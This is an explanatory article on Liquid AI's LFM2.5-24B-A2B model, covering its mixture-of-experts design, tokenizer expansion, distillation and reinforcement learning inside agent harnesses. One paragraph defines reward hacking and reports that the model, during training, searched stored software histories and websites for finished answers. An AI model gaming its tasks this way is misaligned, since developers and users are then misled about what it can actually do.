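# Liquid AI's LFM2.5-24B-A2B, an open-weight model for agents on personal computers

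## What Liquid AI released in October 2026

Liquid AI released LFM2.5-24B-A2B, a large language model, on 13 October 2026. The American company specialises in models small enough to run on phones, laptops and other personal devices. The model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is meant to run agents on a laptop or desktop computer. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search, and reading what they return.

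LFM2.5-24B-A2B is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes, and run it on their own machine. A licence still governs what they may do with it. Most people who use language models instead send their text over the internet to a company's data centre, and the companies behind the strongest models do not release their parameters.

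Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) announced two models, both available on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Liquid AI trained the base model, which has the suffix "-Base", to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, but not to carry out requests. It then trained a copy further in reasoning, following instructions and using tools. This post-trained model has no suffix and is the one for running an agent. The base model is for developers who want to do the later training themselves. Liquid AI recommended the base version of the first LFM2.5 models, in *Introducing LFM2.5*, for heavy fine-tuning (continued training on one's own data), for instance to make an assistant for a single language or profession.

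Both models handle text only. Before the release, a Hugging Face user asked whether the coming model would also understand images. Liquid AI replied that it would not, but that a developer could give it a tool for this, such as a program that extracts the text from a scanned page.

### Reading the name

LFM stands for Liquid Foundation Model. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others adapt to particular uses. The 2.5 marks a revision of the company's second generation, LFM2. The basic design is the same, but the training is longer and includes much more tool use.

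In the model's name, "24B" means that it has 24 billion parameters, the numbers a model stores. "A2B" means that about 2 billion of these are active, or used to process each token. The active count is rounded down in the name. *LFM2.5-24B-A2B API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price-comparison site ModelIndex.ai, lists it as 2.45 billion, about a tenth of the total.

The gap between the two numbers comes from a design called a mixture of experts (MoE). An ordinary "dense" network uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture of experts contains many small sub-networks, the experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them, in this case four out of 64 at each stage. The computer still has to hold all 24 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may need different experts. But it does only about as much arithmetic per token as it would for a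 dense model with 2 or 3 billion parameters. The first number in the name is therefore a rough guide to how much memory the model needs, and the second to how fast it is likely to run.

Some competitors use the same naming scheme. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model from the Chinese company Alibaba that Liquid AI compares with its own, has 35 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active ones.

### An agent at work on a laptop

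The model can only write text, so it needs a second program, called a harness, to work as an agent. The harness gives it instructions, tools and memory. For example, if someone asks an agent on a laptop to research a new housing law on the web and write a two-page briefing, the model needs the harness to open web pages. Liquid AI trained the model inside several harnesses, including two well-known ones, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent.

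The harness first combines its standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request into one long text. The model reads this and writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, in this case the search tool and some search terms. The harness recognises the structure, runs the search and adds the results to the end of the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next call, perhaps to open the second result. This repeats until the model writes the briefing and a final call to save it as a file.

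LFM2.5-24B-A2B is also a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a chain of thought before its answer. In the housing example, it might write that two of the pages give different dates for the law and that the government's own site would settle the matter, before writing the call that opens the site. Users cannot switch this off. The model's predecessor answered at once. Liquid AI's *LFM2-24B-A2B*, the announcement of that earlier model, gave two reasons: a model without reasoning was quicker to finish, and such models tend to be more popular. The company added reasoning to the new model on the grounds that a model that writes quickly has time to write more before it answers.

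The model's decode speed is the number of tokens it produces per second once it has read its input. This matters more for agents than for chatbots, because much of what agents write is never shown to anyone. If the housing briefing takes 20 steps, with 500 tokens of reasoning and tool calls at each, and the finished briefing is 2,000 tokens long, the model has to write 12,000 tokens. At the 184 tokens per second that Liquid AI reports for an Apple M5 Max, a top-end laptop chip, that takes a little over a minute. At 20 tokens per second, it would take ten minutes. Neither figure includes reading the pages or waiting for them to load.

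The text passed back and forth grows with every step, and it must fit in the context window, the most tokens a model can take into account at once. LFM2.5-24B-A2B's window holds 131,072 tokens, four times its predecessor's. A 3,000-word web article in English is roughly 4,000 tokens, so about 30 would fill the window, or fewer in practice because the instructions and the model's own writing also take up room. Once the window is full, the harness must shorten or discard some text, and a fact from the first page may be missing when the model writes the briefing.

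Memory is the other limit on a laptop. Developers usually publish parameters at 16 bits each, so 24 billion of them take up 48 gigabytes, more memory than most laptops have. Quantization reduces this by storing the parameters with fewer bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 8 bits the model shrinks to about 24 gigabytes and at 4 bits to about 12, though real files are somewhat larger, and the context and the computer's other programs need memory too. Liquid AI designed the predecessor, which has the same total size, to fit in 32 gigabytes of memory. A computer with that much memory can run only a quantized version of LFM2.5-24B-A2B.

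In on-policy distillation, a student model learns from its own outputs while a teacher model scores each token. The student writes a briefing itself instead of studying briefings that the teacher has written, as it would in the more familiar kind of distillation. The teacher's scores show where the student went wrong, including in situations that a better model would never have got into. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B*, which announced a smaller model in August 2026, describes a version with several teachers, each a specialist in one field such as mathematics or tool use.

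The second term, reward hacking, means earning a high score in training or testing without doing the intended task. If a training program rewarded briefings for the number of sources they cite, a model could score well by citing pages it had never opened. This is a practical concern for LFM2.5-24B-A2B, because Liquid AI reports that during training the model searched the stored history of software projects and public websites for finished answers.

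### Liquid AI and its line of models

Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner, Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus, four researchers from the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded Liquid AI in 2023. They presented the company that December in Liquid AI's *A New Generation of AI Models from First Principles* (2023), and from the start they intended to depart from the standard design of language models. The LFM2 generation appeared in July 2025, according to Product Hunt's *LFM2* listing, and later grew to include models for images and sound. The first LFM2.5 models, released on 5 January 2026, had about 1.2 billion parameters and included Japanese, vision and audio versions. LFM2-24B-A2B followed in February and LFM2.5-2.6B in August. The last and largest LFM2.5 model, LFM2.5-24B-A2B, came out in October; the smallest in the series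 has 230 million parameters. Two weeks later Liquid AI began its next generation, LFM3, with models of around 2 billion parameters.

Liquid AI released LFM2-24B-A2B in February, a month after the first small LFM2.5 models, so the version numbers don't follow the release order. The February model was an early checkpoint, a copy saved during training, after 17 trillion tokens of text. Liquid AI said that an LFM2.5-24B-A2B would follow once that phase of training was complete. The October model went through 33 trillion tokens in the same phase, then a great deal of later training that the February model never had. Liquid AI's *LFM2-24B-A2B* documentation page now marks the older model as deprecated and directs readers to its successor. Reviews and benchmark scores from before October 2026 that mention a "24B-A2B" model from Liquid AI refer to the older model and are of little use for judging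 the new one.

### Why run an agent locally

Privacy is the plainest reason. If the person who wants the housing briefing also has confidential letters from tenants, an agent that uses a cloud model must send the text of those letters to the company that runs the model. With a local model, the letters can stay on the laptop. Liquid AI's *LFM2-24B-A2B* model card, a sheet of notes for users of the February model, suggests using it with legal, medical and corporate documents, and for a customer-support agent that looks up records without any data leaving a company's network. However, this protects only data that stays on the machine. If an agent searches the web and puts a tenant's name in a query, the search engine receives the name.

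A local model also works without an internet connection. On a train with no signal, it could write the briefing from web pages the user had already saved, but it could not gather new ones.

Running an agent locally also avoids cloud providers' charges per token, which add up because the model has to take in the growing text again at every step. Liquid AI argues that without this charge people will use agents differently, running many at a time and leaving them to work in the background around the clock. The saving depends on what they would otherwise have paid. Liquid AI also sells cloud access to LFM2.5-24B-A2B, and the day after the release ModelIndex.ai listed the price as $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.70 per million written. If the model reads 50,000 tokens at each of the 20 steps of the housing briefing, it reads a million tokens and writes 12,000 in total, which costs about six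 cents. Saving that amount once would hardly justify buying a better laptop, but a hundred briefings a day would cost about $6, enough to make the comparison with the cost of one's own hardware and electricity matter. The saving is larger for someone who would otherwise use a more expensive cloud model, provided that the local model does the work well enough.

### What Liquid AI claims for the model

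Liquid AI opened its announcement with two claims. The first is that LFM2.5-24B-A2B performs better as an agent than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about 50% more total and active parameters. On LiveClaw, a test of agents, LFM2.5-24B-A2B scored 48.09 and the Qwen model scored 38.19. The second claim is that LFM2.5-24B-A2B runs up to 1.7 times as fast as comparable mixture-of-experts models on a user's own device, which Liquid AI attributes to the small number of parameters active for each token.

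## How the model works

Every token that LFM2.5-24B-A2B reads or writes goes through the same series of calculations. Suppose the agent in the housing example has opened a page that says "The new law takes effect in March". A program called a tokenizer cuts the sentence into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The model turns these numbers into vectors (lists of numbers), passes the vectors through 40 layers, and uses the last vector to predict the next token.

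### The tokenizer

Liquid AI's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding. Its vocabulary starts with 256 tokens, one for each possible value of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. A program finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. A common word such as "law" becomes a single token, while a rare surname stays split into several. The single bytes remain in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer can encode any text, but it splits text in a language that was scarce in the sample into many small tokens.

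The model stores a vector of 2,048 numbers, called an embedding, for each of the 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The embedding of "law" starts out the same in every sentence, and the model's layers then modify it to reflect the words around it.

### The 40 layers

Each layer has two parts. The first mixes information between tokens, and the second processes each token separately. Each part adds its result to the token's vector instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use the results of earlier ones.

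In 30 of the 40 layers, the mixing part is a gated short convolution, and in the other ten it is grouped-query attention. Liquid AI gives these counts for LFM2-24B-A2B, and the October model keeps the same layers. The two kinds are interleaved, and the February model's configuration file starts with two convolution layers, then one attention layer, then three more convolution layers. In the first two layers, the second part is an ordinary dense network, which Liquid AI chose for training stability. In the other 38, it is a set of 64 experts.

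### Gated short convolution

A gated short convolution combines each token with the two before it. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) defines it in four steps:

| Step | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| (B, C, h̃) = Linear(h) | A learned matrix turns each token's vector h into three vectors of the same length |
| y = B ⊙ h̃ | The first gate, B, scales h̃ |
| z = Conv₃(y) | Each token receives a weighted sum of its own y and those of the two tokens before it |
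| o = Linear_out(C ⊙ z) | The second gate, C, scales the sum, and another learned matrix produces the output o |

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number. The subscript 3 is the size of the kernel, the set of weights used in the sum. The vector has 2,048 positions, called channels. Each channel has its own three weights, and the channels do not mix until the last step.

The following example uses made-up numbers for a single channel and the phrase "not yet law". The current token is "law".

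| Token | h̃ | Gate B | y | Kernel weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| yet | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| law | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The contributions add up to z = 5. If gate C for "law" is 0.4, the channel passes on 2. The kernel weights are fixed after training, but the model computes the gates afresh from each token. Here the gate removed "yet" and let "not" through in full. When the next token arrives, the window moves forward by one and "not" drops out.

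This takes little memory and computation, because the layer needs only the last few values of y, however long the text is. In the source code of vLLM, a program for running models on servers, each convolution layer has a small store whose size depends on the length of the vector and the kernel, but not on the length of the text. But each convolution reaches back only two tokens, so even 30 in a row can carry information forward by at most 60 tokens. If a web page gave the date of the law 20,000 tokens ago, the convolutions alone could not bring it to the sentence the model is now writing.

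### Grouped-query attention

An attention layer can draw directly on any earlier token in the context window. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector, then scores how well the current token's query matches the key of each token up to that point. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one and outputs the weighted average of the values. In the housing example, a query from the words "in force from" could match the key of "March" thousands of tokens earlier, and the value of "March" would then dominate the average.

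The layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, which can each learn to select different information. The 24B model has the same attention settings as the smaller LFM2-8B-A1B, which has 32 heads, each with queries of 64 numbers.

The computer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with every token. In ordinary multi-head attention, each of the 32 heads would have its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, there are only eight sets, each shared by four heads. An attention layer therefore stores 1,024 numbers per token (eight keys and eight values of 64 numbers each) instead of 4,096. The four heads still compute separate queries, so they can give different weights to the same tokens. Only 10 of the 40 layers use attention, so the whole cache is a sixteenth of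 the size it would be with ordinary multi-head attention in every layer.

### How the router chooses experts

After the mixing step, the token's vector goes to the experts. Each expert is a small network that converts the vector's 2,048 numbers into 1,536 intermediate ones and back, using its own gate. The router chooses experts again for every token at each of the 38 layers, so a single token may pass through 152 experts. The name "expert" can misleadingly suggest a specialist in a subject such as law or chemistry.

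The router has a learned vector for each expert. It multiplies each one by the token's vector, and a sigmoid function turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The four experts with the highest scores process the token. The router then divides each of their scores by the sum of all four and uses the results as weights for combining the experts' outputs. If the scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the weights are 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10.

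Without balancing, a router tends to favour a few experts early in training. Those experts then get more training, which makes the router favour them even more, and others go largely unused. The router of LFM2-8B-A1B, described in the *LFM2 Technical Report*, counters this with a bias for each expert, a number that training raises if the expert is underused and lowers if it is overused. Oakland University's *Mixture of Experts (GLM-5)*, a teaching demonstration of the same kind of router in another model, shows that the bias affects which experts are selected but not their weights. Suppose that a fifth expert had a score of 0.18 in the example above. A bias of 0.03 would raise it to 0.21, past the expert with 0.2, but the router would still calculate its weight from 0.18.

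LFM2-8B-A1B has 32 experts per layer, which gives 35,960 ways to choose four. Liquid AI doubled the number to 64 in LFM2.5-24B-A2B because the resulting 635,376 combinations allow finer distinctions between tokens. It also made each expert slightly narrower to limit the number of active parameters.

### Why a tenth of the parameters are active

The dimensions that Liquid AI has published are enough to work out both numbers in the model's name. An expert consists of three matrices of 2,048 by 1,536, or 9.4 million parameters. The same arithmetic for the other parts gives these totals, in millions:

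| Part | Stored | Used for each token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts in 38 layers | 22,951 | 1,434 |
| Dense networks in the first two layers | 145 | 145 |
| 30 convolutions | 504 | 504 |
| Ten attention blocks and the routers | 110 | 110 |
| Embeddings | 262 | 262 |
| Total, approximately | 23,970 | 2,455 |

The experts account for 96% of the stored parameters, and each token uses one in 16 of those parameters. Each token also uses all the other parameters, which brings its share of the total to about a tenth. The embeddings count in full because the model uses them again after the last of its 40 layers, when it compares the final vector with the embedding of every entry in the vocabulary to calculate each entry's probability of being the next token.

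The nine tenths of the model that one token leaves unused are soon needed for later tokens. If the routers chose at random, 50 tokens would use about 96% of the experts in every layer. Real choices are not random, but the biases push the routers towards using the experts evenly. A computer that kept most of the experts on its disk would have to fetch new ones for almost every token, and disks are far slower than memory.

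### A search on real devices

Liquid AI chose this mixture of convolution and attention by testing candidate designs on the kind of hardware its customers would use. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report*, it trained each candidate on a reference dataset and scored it on more than 50 internal tests, including reasoning, tool use and long texts. It also ran the candidates on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra phone and an AMD Ryzen HX 370 laptop processor, measuring the time to the first token, the time for each later token and peak memory use. It rejected candidates that were too slow or too large, then kept those that no other candidate beat on quality, speed and memory together.

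STAR, an earlier Liquid AI project, judged a design's quality by how well it predicted text and its efficiency by the size of its cache. These measures turned out to be poor guides to test scores and speed on a device. According to the report, measuring those directly matters more than the choice of search method.

The candidates included popular alternatives to attention, such as linear attention and state-space models like Mamba, which compress the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. They also included liquid time-constant networks, a line of research by Hasani that gave the company its name. The final design uses none of these. Many of the alternatives already contain a short convolution, and the search could keep that and discard the rest. Once the model had a few attention layers to retrieve distant information, the other parts did not improve overall quality and usually made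 the model slower or larger.

This is good evidence for small models on phones and laptops, but weaker evidence for LFM2.5-24B-A2B. The report covers models of up to 8.3 billion parameters, and the search measured memory at contexts of 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. Liquid AI scaled the result up to 24 billion parameters and 131,072 tokens, and a different mixture might be better at that size.

The report also compared the finished models with open-weight models of similar size from other companies. This table shows the number of tokens per second that some of them wrote on the laptop processor, after an input of about 1,000 or 4,000 tokens and with parameters stored at 4 bits:

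| Model | After 1,000 tokens | After 4,000 tokens | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 74.9 | 69.1 | −8% |
| Granite-4.0-H-Tiny | 55.0 | 52.1 | −5% |
| LFM2-2.6B | 50.3 | 46.8 | −7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.3 | 28.2 | −26% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.0 | 31.6 | −4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.0 | 22.2 | −28% |

Llama and Qwen3, which use attention over the full text in every layer, lost about a quarter of their speed as the input grew. The LFM2 models lost much less, which matters for an agent whose text keeps growing. But Granite-4.0-H-Tiny and Gemma, which limit full attention in other ways, slowed just as little. LFM2-8B-A1B differed from them in its higher starting speed.

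Google's Gemma-3-1B was faster than LFM2-1.2B in all four measurements on the laptop. On a Galaxy S25 phone, the mixture-of-experts model LFM2-8B-A1B generated text faster than the dense LFM2-2.6B (48.6 tokens per second against 33.8) but processed its input more slowly (85 against 143). Liquid AI said that the code for running mixture-of-experts models on the processors in these devices could still be much improved.

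### A longer context window

Liquid AI lists two changes to the architecture since LFM2-24B-A2B. The context window grew from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens, and the vocabulary from about 65,000 to 128,000 entries.

The longer window added no parameters, because an attention layer uses the same matrices at any window length and a convolution covers only three tokens. But the model had to learn to work over greater distances. Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so LFM2 models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The match between a query and a key then reflects how far apart their tokens are. Distances above 32,768 tokens were new to the model, so Liquid AI added a late phase of training on long texts. A full window also takes more computation and memory than before, because each attention layer has four times as many keys to compare and store.

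### Expanding the vocabulary of a trained model

The original tokenizer handled English, code and seven other languages well, but split Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese text into many fragments, each of which requires a full pass through the model's layers. Replacing a tokenizer normally means retraining the model from scratch, because each embedding belongs to a particular token, so Liquid AI extended the original one instead. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran et al., 2026) describes how the company did this for LFM2-8B-A1B. Liquid AI used the same method for the 24B model.

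The researchers kept all the tokenizer's existing merges and learned new ones from a sample with more languages. Of the 64,400 old tokens, 63,151 remained single tokens and kept their embeddings. Each of the roughly 62,000 new tokens is a sequence of old ones, so the researchers could set its initial embedding to the average of theirs. For example, a new token made from two old ones with embeddings (2, 0) and (4, 6) starts at (3, 3). Averaging keeps the values at their usual size, whereas a sum would grow with the length of the sequence.

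The model's average score on eight tests fell from 44.7 to 38.9 right after the vocabulary swap. The researchers then trained only the new embeddings on 600 billion tokens, which raised the score to 43.7. Next, they trained the whole model on another 400 billion tokens in a balanced mixture of languages, and the score reached 48.3. They attribute the gain over the original score to the additional training rather than the new vocabulary, which seems right, since any model would probably benefit from 400 billion more tokens.

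Smith and colleagues tried two variants that failed. When they let the old embeddings change in the first stage too, the score on a programming test fell from 43.9 to 1.8 and the model began to repeat itself. When they used mostly English text in the second stage, the model scored 27.0 on a set of mathematics problems in English, against 61.8 with the balanced mixture. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed in either case. A model can still rank four given answers correctly after it has lost the ability to write a coherent one, so a multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a modified model still works.

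The benefit of the larger vocabulary depends on the language. Thai text takes 4.0 times fewer tokens than before, Hindi 2.4 times fewer and Korean 1.19 times fewer, while English takes practically as many. But the larger vocabulary also slowed the 8B model by 7 to 10% per token, because the model must compare its final vector with twice as many embeddings. Smith and colleagues estimate that the 8B model writes Thai about 3.7 times as fast as before and English 6 to 9% more slowly. The slowdown should be smaller in the 24B model, because the extra embeddings add about 5% to its active parameters, from 2.33 to 2.45 billion, compared with more than 8% in the 8B model.

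PyTorchKR's *Liquid AI, 활성 2B로 로컬 에이전트를 돌리는 MoE 추론 모델 LFM2.5-24B-A2B 공개* (2026), an article from a Korean community of AI developers, independently tested the 24B model itself on Korean Wikipedia articles. The articles took 16.7% fewer tokens than with LFM2-24B-A2B, close to the 16% reduction implied by Liquid AI's ratio of 1.19 for Korean. LFM2.5-24B-A2B's context window also holds four times as many tokens as its predecessor's, and each token covers more Korean text on average, so the model can take in about 4.8 times as much Korean.

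## How it was trained to act as an agent

A new network's parameters are random numbers, so it produces gibberish. Liquid AI turned such a network into an agent in three phases: pre-training, mid-training and post-training.

### Pre-training and mid-training

In pre-training, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually comes next in the text. For example, if the model gives "March" a probability of 0.2 after "The new law takes effect in", and "March" is the next word, the error is 1.61. At a probability of 0.5, the error would be 0.69. Training adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the error, then repeats this with more text.

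Liquid AI extended this phase from the February model's 17 trillion tokens to 33 trillion. It must have switched to the larger vocabulary after the first 17 trillion, since the February model still had the old one. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, or roughly 5 × 10²³ operations for 33 trillion tokens. The mixture of experts makes the model faster to run, and it also cut the training computation to about a tenth of what a dense network with 24 billion parameters would have needed.

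Mid-training uses the same signal on more carefully chosen material. Liquid AI ran it in two phases. The first covered 2 trillion tokens with a context window of 32,000 tokens, and gave extra weight to reasoning, mathematics, code, instruction following and multilingual text. The second covered 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pre-training total, with the full window of 131,072 tokens, and gave extra weight to long texts.

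Both phases included tool calls and records of multi-turn conversations and tasks. To predict the next token in such a record, a model has to learn that a search often follows a question about recent events and that a corrected call often follows an error message. It learns these patterns from text before any stage of training rewards it for finishing a task.

The downloadable base model is the version from the end of mid-training, so its training data already included many tool calls. The three published figures add up to 35.3 trillion tokens. According to PyTorchKR, the model card lists a total of 36 trillion, and rounding may explain the difference.

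### Fine-tuning and the specialist teachers

Post-training had five stages: supervised fine-tuning, the training of specialist teachers, two rounds of on-policy distillation, and then reinforcement learning inside harnesses. Liquid AI described these only briefly in its October announcement. In August, it had explained in more detail how it trained the smaller LFM2.5-2.6B, which went through the same stages but with only one round of distillation. Those details are probably a good guide to the 24B model, but the October announcement does not confirm that they all apply.

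In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained on complete examples of the behaviour its developers want. An example might contain a request, a chain of thought, a tool call, the tool's result and a final answer. The model again learns to predict the next token, but developers usually score only its predictions of the tokens it would have to write itself, not those in the request or the tool results. Given a request for a housing briefing, a base model might continue with a second request, as if completing a list. After fine-tuning, it starts a chain of thought and calls the search tool.

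This stage also prepares the model for the later ones. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time, so it can't improve a model that never finishes a task. For LFM2.5-2.6B, Liquid AI ran two rounds of fine-tuning, one across all subjects and another on priority skills such as reasoning and tool use. Together, the two rounds used about seven times as much material as it had used for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, an earlier mixture-of-experts model in the series.

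Liquid AI then made copies of the fine-tuned model and trained each one to be a specialist, through more fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model is given a problem without an example answer. It writes its own attempts, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The smaller model's specialists learned from verifiable rewards, which are scores based on checks a program can run. The program might compare the final number in a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a project's tests for a programming task.

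The smaller model had one specialist each for instruction following, mathematics, knowledge (including how to avoid making things up), code, tool use and long context. Liquid AI trained them separately because updates from unrelated subjects interfere with each other. A change that helps a model keep to a 100-word limit, for example, could also cut short the reasoning it needs for a difficult proof. It doesn't matter if a specialist gets worse outside its own field, because it is used only to teach the smaller model.

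### On-policy distillation

The specialists' skills then had to be combined in one model, the student. In the smaller model's training, the student started from the same fine-tuned copy as its teachers, the specialists. It was therefore the same size as them, although distillation is best known as a way to compress a large model into a small one.

For each prompt, the teacher for that subject reads the student's response and, at each position, calculates how probable each possible next token would have been if the teacher had been writing. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) gives the standard objective for several teachers, a quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

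L = E[ (1/|y|) Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) ]

Here y is a response that the student wrote, and |y| is its length in tokens. At position t, pₜ stands for the student's probabilities for the next token and qₜ for those of the teacher in charge of that prompt's subject. E means the average over many prompts and responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical:

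KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

Suppose that the web page gives March as the date of the housing law, but the student has written "starts in May". The probabilities here are made up:

| Token the student wrote | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | ln(student / teacher) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| starts | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
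| in | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.12 |
| May | 0.60 | 0.03 | 3.00 |

The average is 1.03, and nearly all of it comes from "May". Training will make "May" much less likely after this text and "in" slightly more likely. The wrong date might also have lowered a single score for the whole briefing, but that score would not have shown which of several thousand tokens was wrong.

The table uses a shortcut that counts only the tokens the student wrote. The full formula also counts those it might have written. If the student's probabilities for the third token were 0.6 for May, 0.3 for March and 0.1 for June, and the teacher's were 0.03, 0.9 and 0.07, the divergence at that position would be 1.797 − 0.330 + 0.036, or about 1.50. The shortcut gives the same result on average over many samples, but single values vary widely, such as 3.00 when the student writes "May" and −1.10 when it writes "March". *Motif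 3* (2026), a technical report on another language model, describes training with the shortcut, while the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the whole vocabulary. Liquid AI says only that its teachers give feedback on each token.

The order of p and q in the formula matters. The formula uses the student's probabilities as weights, so it mainly penalises the student for writing things that the teacher would not. If the teacher is equally likely to use either of two wordings and the student always uses the same one, the divergence is only 0.69. If p and q were swapped, the divergence would be infinite, and the student would have to learn both wordings.

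### Why not copy the teacher's text?

Imitating text that a teacher has written is the older and simpler method. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) traces its history to Hinton and colleagues, who in 2015 trained a student to match a teacher's probabilities. In 2016, Kim and Rush applied the idea to whole texts written by the teacher. Work on on-policy distillation of language models followed in 2024, from Gu and colleagues and from Agarwal and colleagues, whose paper is titled *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models: Learning from Self-Generated Mistakes*.

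The subtitle refers to a weakness of imitation. A good teacher's briefings never give the wrong month, so a student trained only on them never sees what to do after mistakenly writing "May". When the student works alone, each mistake becomes part of the text it reads next and can lead to others. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* calls this exposure bias.

Agents are especially likely to get into situations that the teacher's examples do not cover because they take so many steps. If the chance of this is 5% at each step, it will happen at least once in 64% of 20-step tasks. On-policy distillation trains the student in those situations. If the student calls the search tool with a badly formed query and gets an error message, the teacher's scores on the next few tokens show how to recover.

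The teacher's part also takes fairly little compute. *Open-MOPD* (2026) describes how the teacher can process the whole response in one pass instead of writing a response one token at a time. But the student has to write new responses throughout training, whereas a stored set of teacher texts can be reused many times.

The method depends on the teacher scoring text well even when it would not have written that text itself. If the two models are too different, the teacher gives tiny probabilities to much of what the student writes, and the corrections become large and erratic. Liquid AI says starting the smaller model's teachers and student from the same copy kept the feedback close enough to what the student already tended to write to avoid destabilising it.

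### Several teachers, one student

Other developers combined specialists in the same way in 2026. *Motif 3* describes merging seven specialists, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes merging twelve, each with 250 billion parameters. Twelve teacher models of that size do not fit on the chips at once, so the Solar developers kept copies in ordinary memory and loaded each one when its turn came. Both projects sent each prompt to a single specialist, as Liquid AI did for LFM2.5-2.6B.

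A student model can learn more from some teachers than from others, even when each prompt goes to the right teacher. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found this in experiments with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models at three sizes. The student did no better than one taught by the best single specialist, and it gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. The instruction-following teacher's feedback varied several times as much as the mathematics teacher's and dominated the updates. Rescaling each subject's feedback by its spread improved the student, mostly by reducing the influence of the instruction-following feedback.

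In *Latent-MOPD* (2026), which used a more elaborate method, a student with 1.5 billion parameters also learned to match its teachers' internal vectors, and it beat the best teacher on five of nine tests.

LFM2.5-24B-A2B is strongest at following instructions and weaker at coding. A similar imbalance in its teachers' feedback or the model's small size could explain this pattern equally well. Liquid AI's announcement doesn't include scores for the teachers, which would help identify the cause.

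The 24B model went through two rounds of distillation. The first used teachers for non-agentic work, where the student typically answers a prompt directly, such as a math problem or a request for text in a set format. The second used teachers for agentic work, where the teacher has to evaluate whether each tool call makes sense given everything before it.

Liquid AI does not explain why it split this training into two rounds. One likely advantage is that long agentic transcripts and short answers do not interfere with each other in the same update. The risk is that the model loses some of what it learned in the first round during the second, a common problem when developers train a model on one kind of task after another.

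### Reinforcement learning inside harnesses

In the last stage, the model learned from the results of its own work, because a model that matches its teacher models at every token can still fail a task when they make mistakes. Liquid AI ran it inside OpenClaw, Hermes Agent, Pi and OpenCode; people use Pi and OpenCode mainly for programming. The model received the same instructions, tool descriptions and results as it would in real use.

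For LFM2.5-2.6B, the tasks resembled office work, such as research, writing, data analysis and managing documents. The training program picked a task, then a harness at random. Harnesses differ in their instructions, their tools and how they present results, so a model that has practised in only one may do poorly in another. Practice in OpenClaw may also raise the model's scores on tests that use OpenClaw, which would affect the comparison with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

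The reward depended on the outcome and had three parts: another language model graded the work against a list of criteria, programs checked what they could, and there was a "hard safety gate". Liquid AI does not define the gate, but the term normally means that the model gets no reward if it takes an unsafe action, however good the result. For the housing briefing, a program could check that the file exists and is two pages long, while the grading model would have to judge whether the summary of the law is clear.

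Liquid AI used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. If four attempts at the briefing earn rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, the average is 0.6. Training makes every token of the best attempt somewhat more likely and every token of the worst less likely, and leaves the middle two alone. If all four had earned the same reward, the model would learn nothing from them, so tasks are most useful when the model succeeds only some of the time.

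This signal is much coarser than a teacher's. An attempt of 12,000 tokens gets one number, so a pointless search in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the search that found the answer. The difference between them emerges only over many attempts. Doing the distillation first makes sense because the model then succeeds often enough for the comparisons to be informative.

### The system that ran the training

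Reinforcement learning of this kind needs a model that changes constantly, thousands of working computers for it to act on, and harnesses that were not designed for training. Liquid AI has described the system it built for LFM2.5-2.6B:

| Part | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Training engine | Updates the parameters, using FSDP, a method of spreading a model over many chips |
| Rollout engine | Runs the latest version of the model to produce its reasoning and tool calls, using the program SGLang |
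| Sandbox service | Gives each attempt its own closed-off environment, where the harness runs and carries out the calls |
| Harness proxy | Records the exact tokens that pass between the harness and the model |

A program called verl starts the attempts (called rollouts), collects the records and rewards, and passes them to the training engine. The updated model then goes to the rollout engine for the next attempts.

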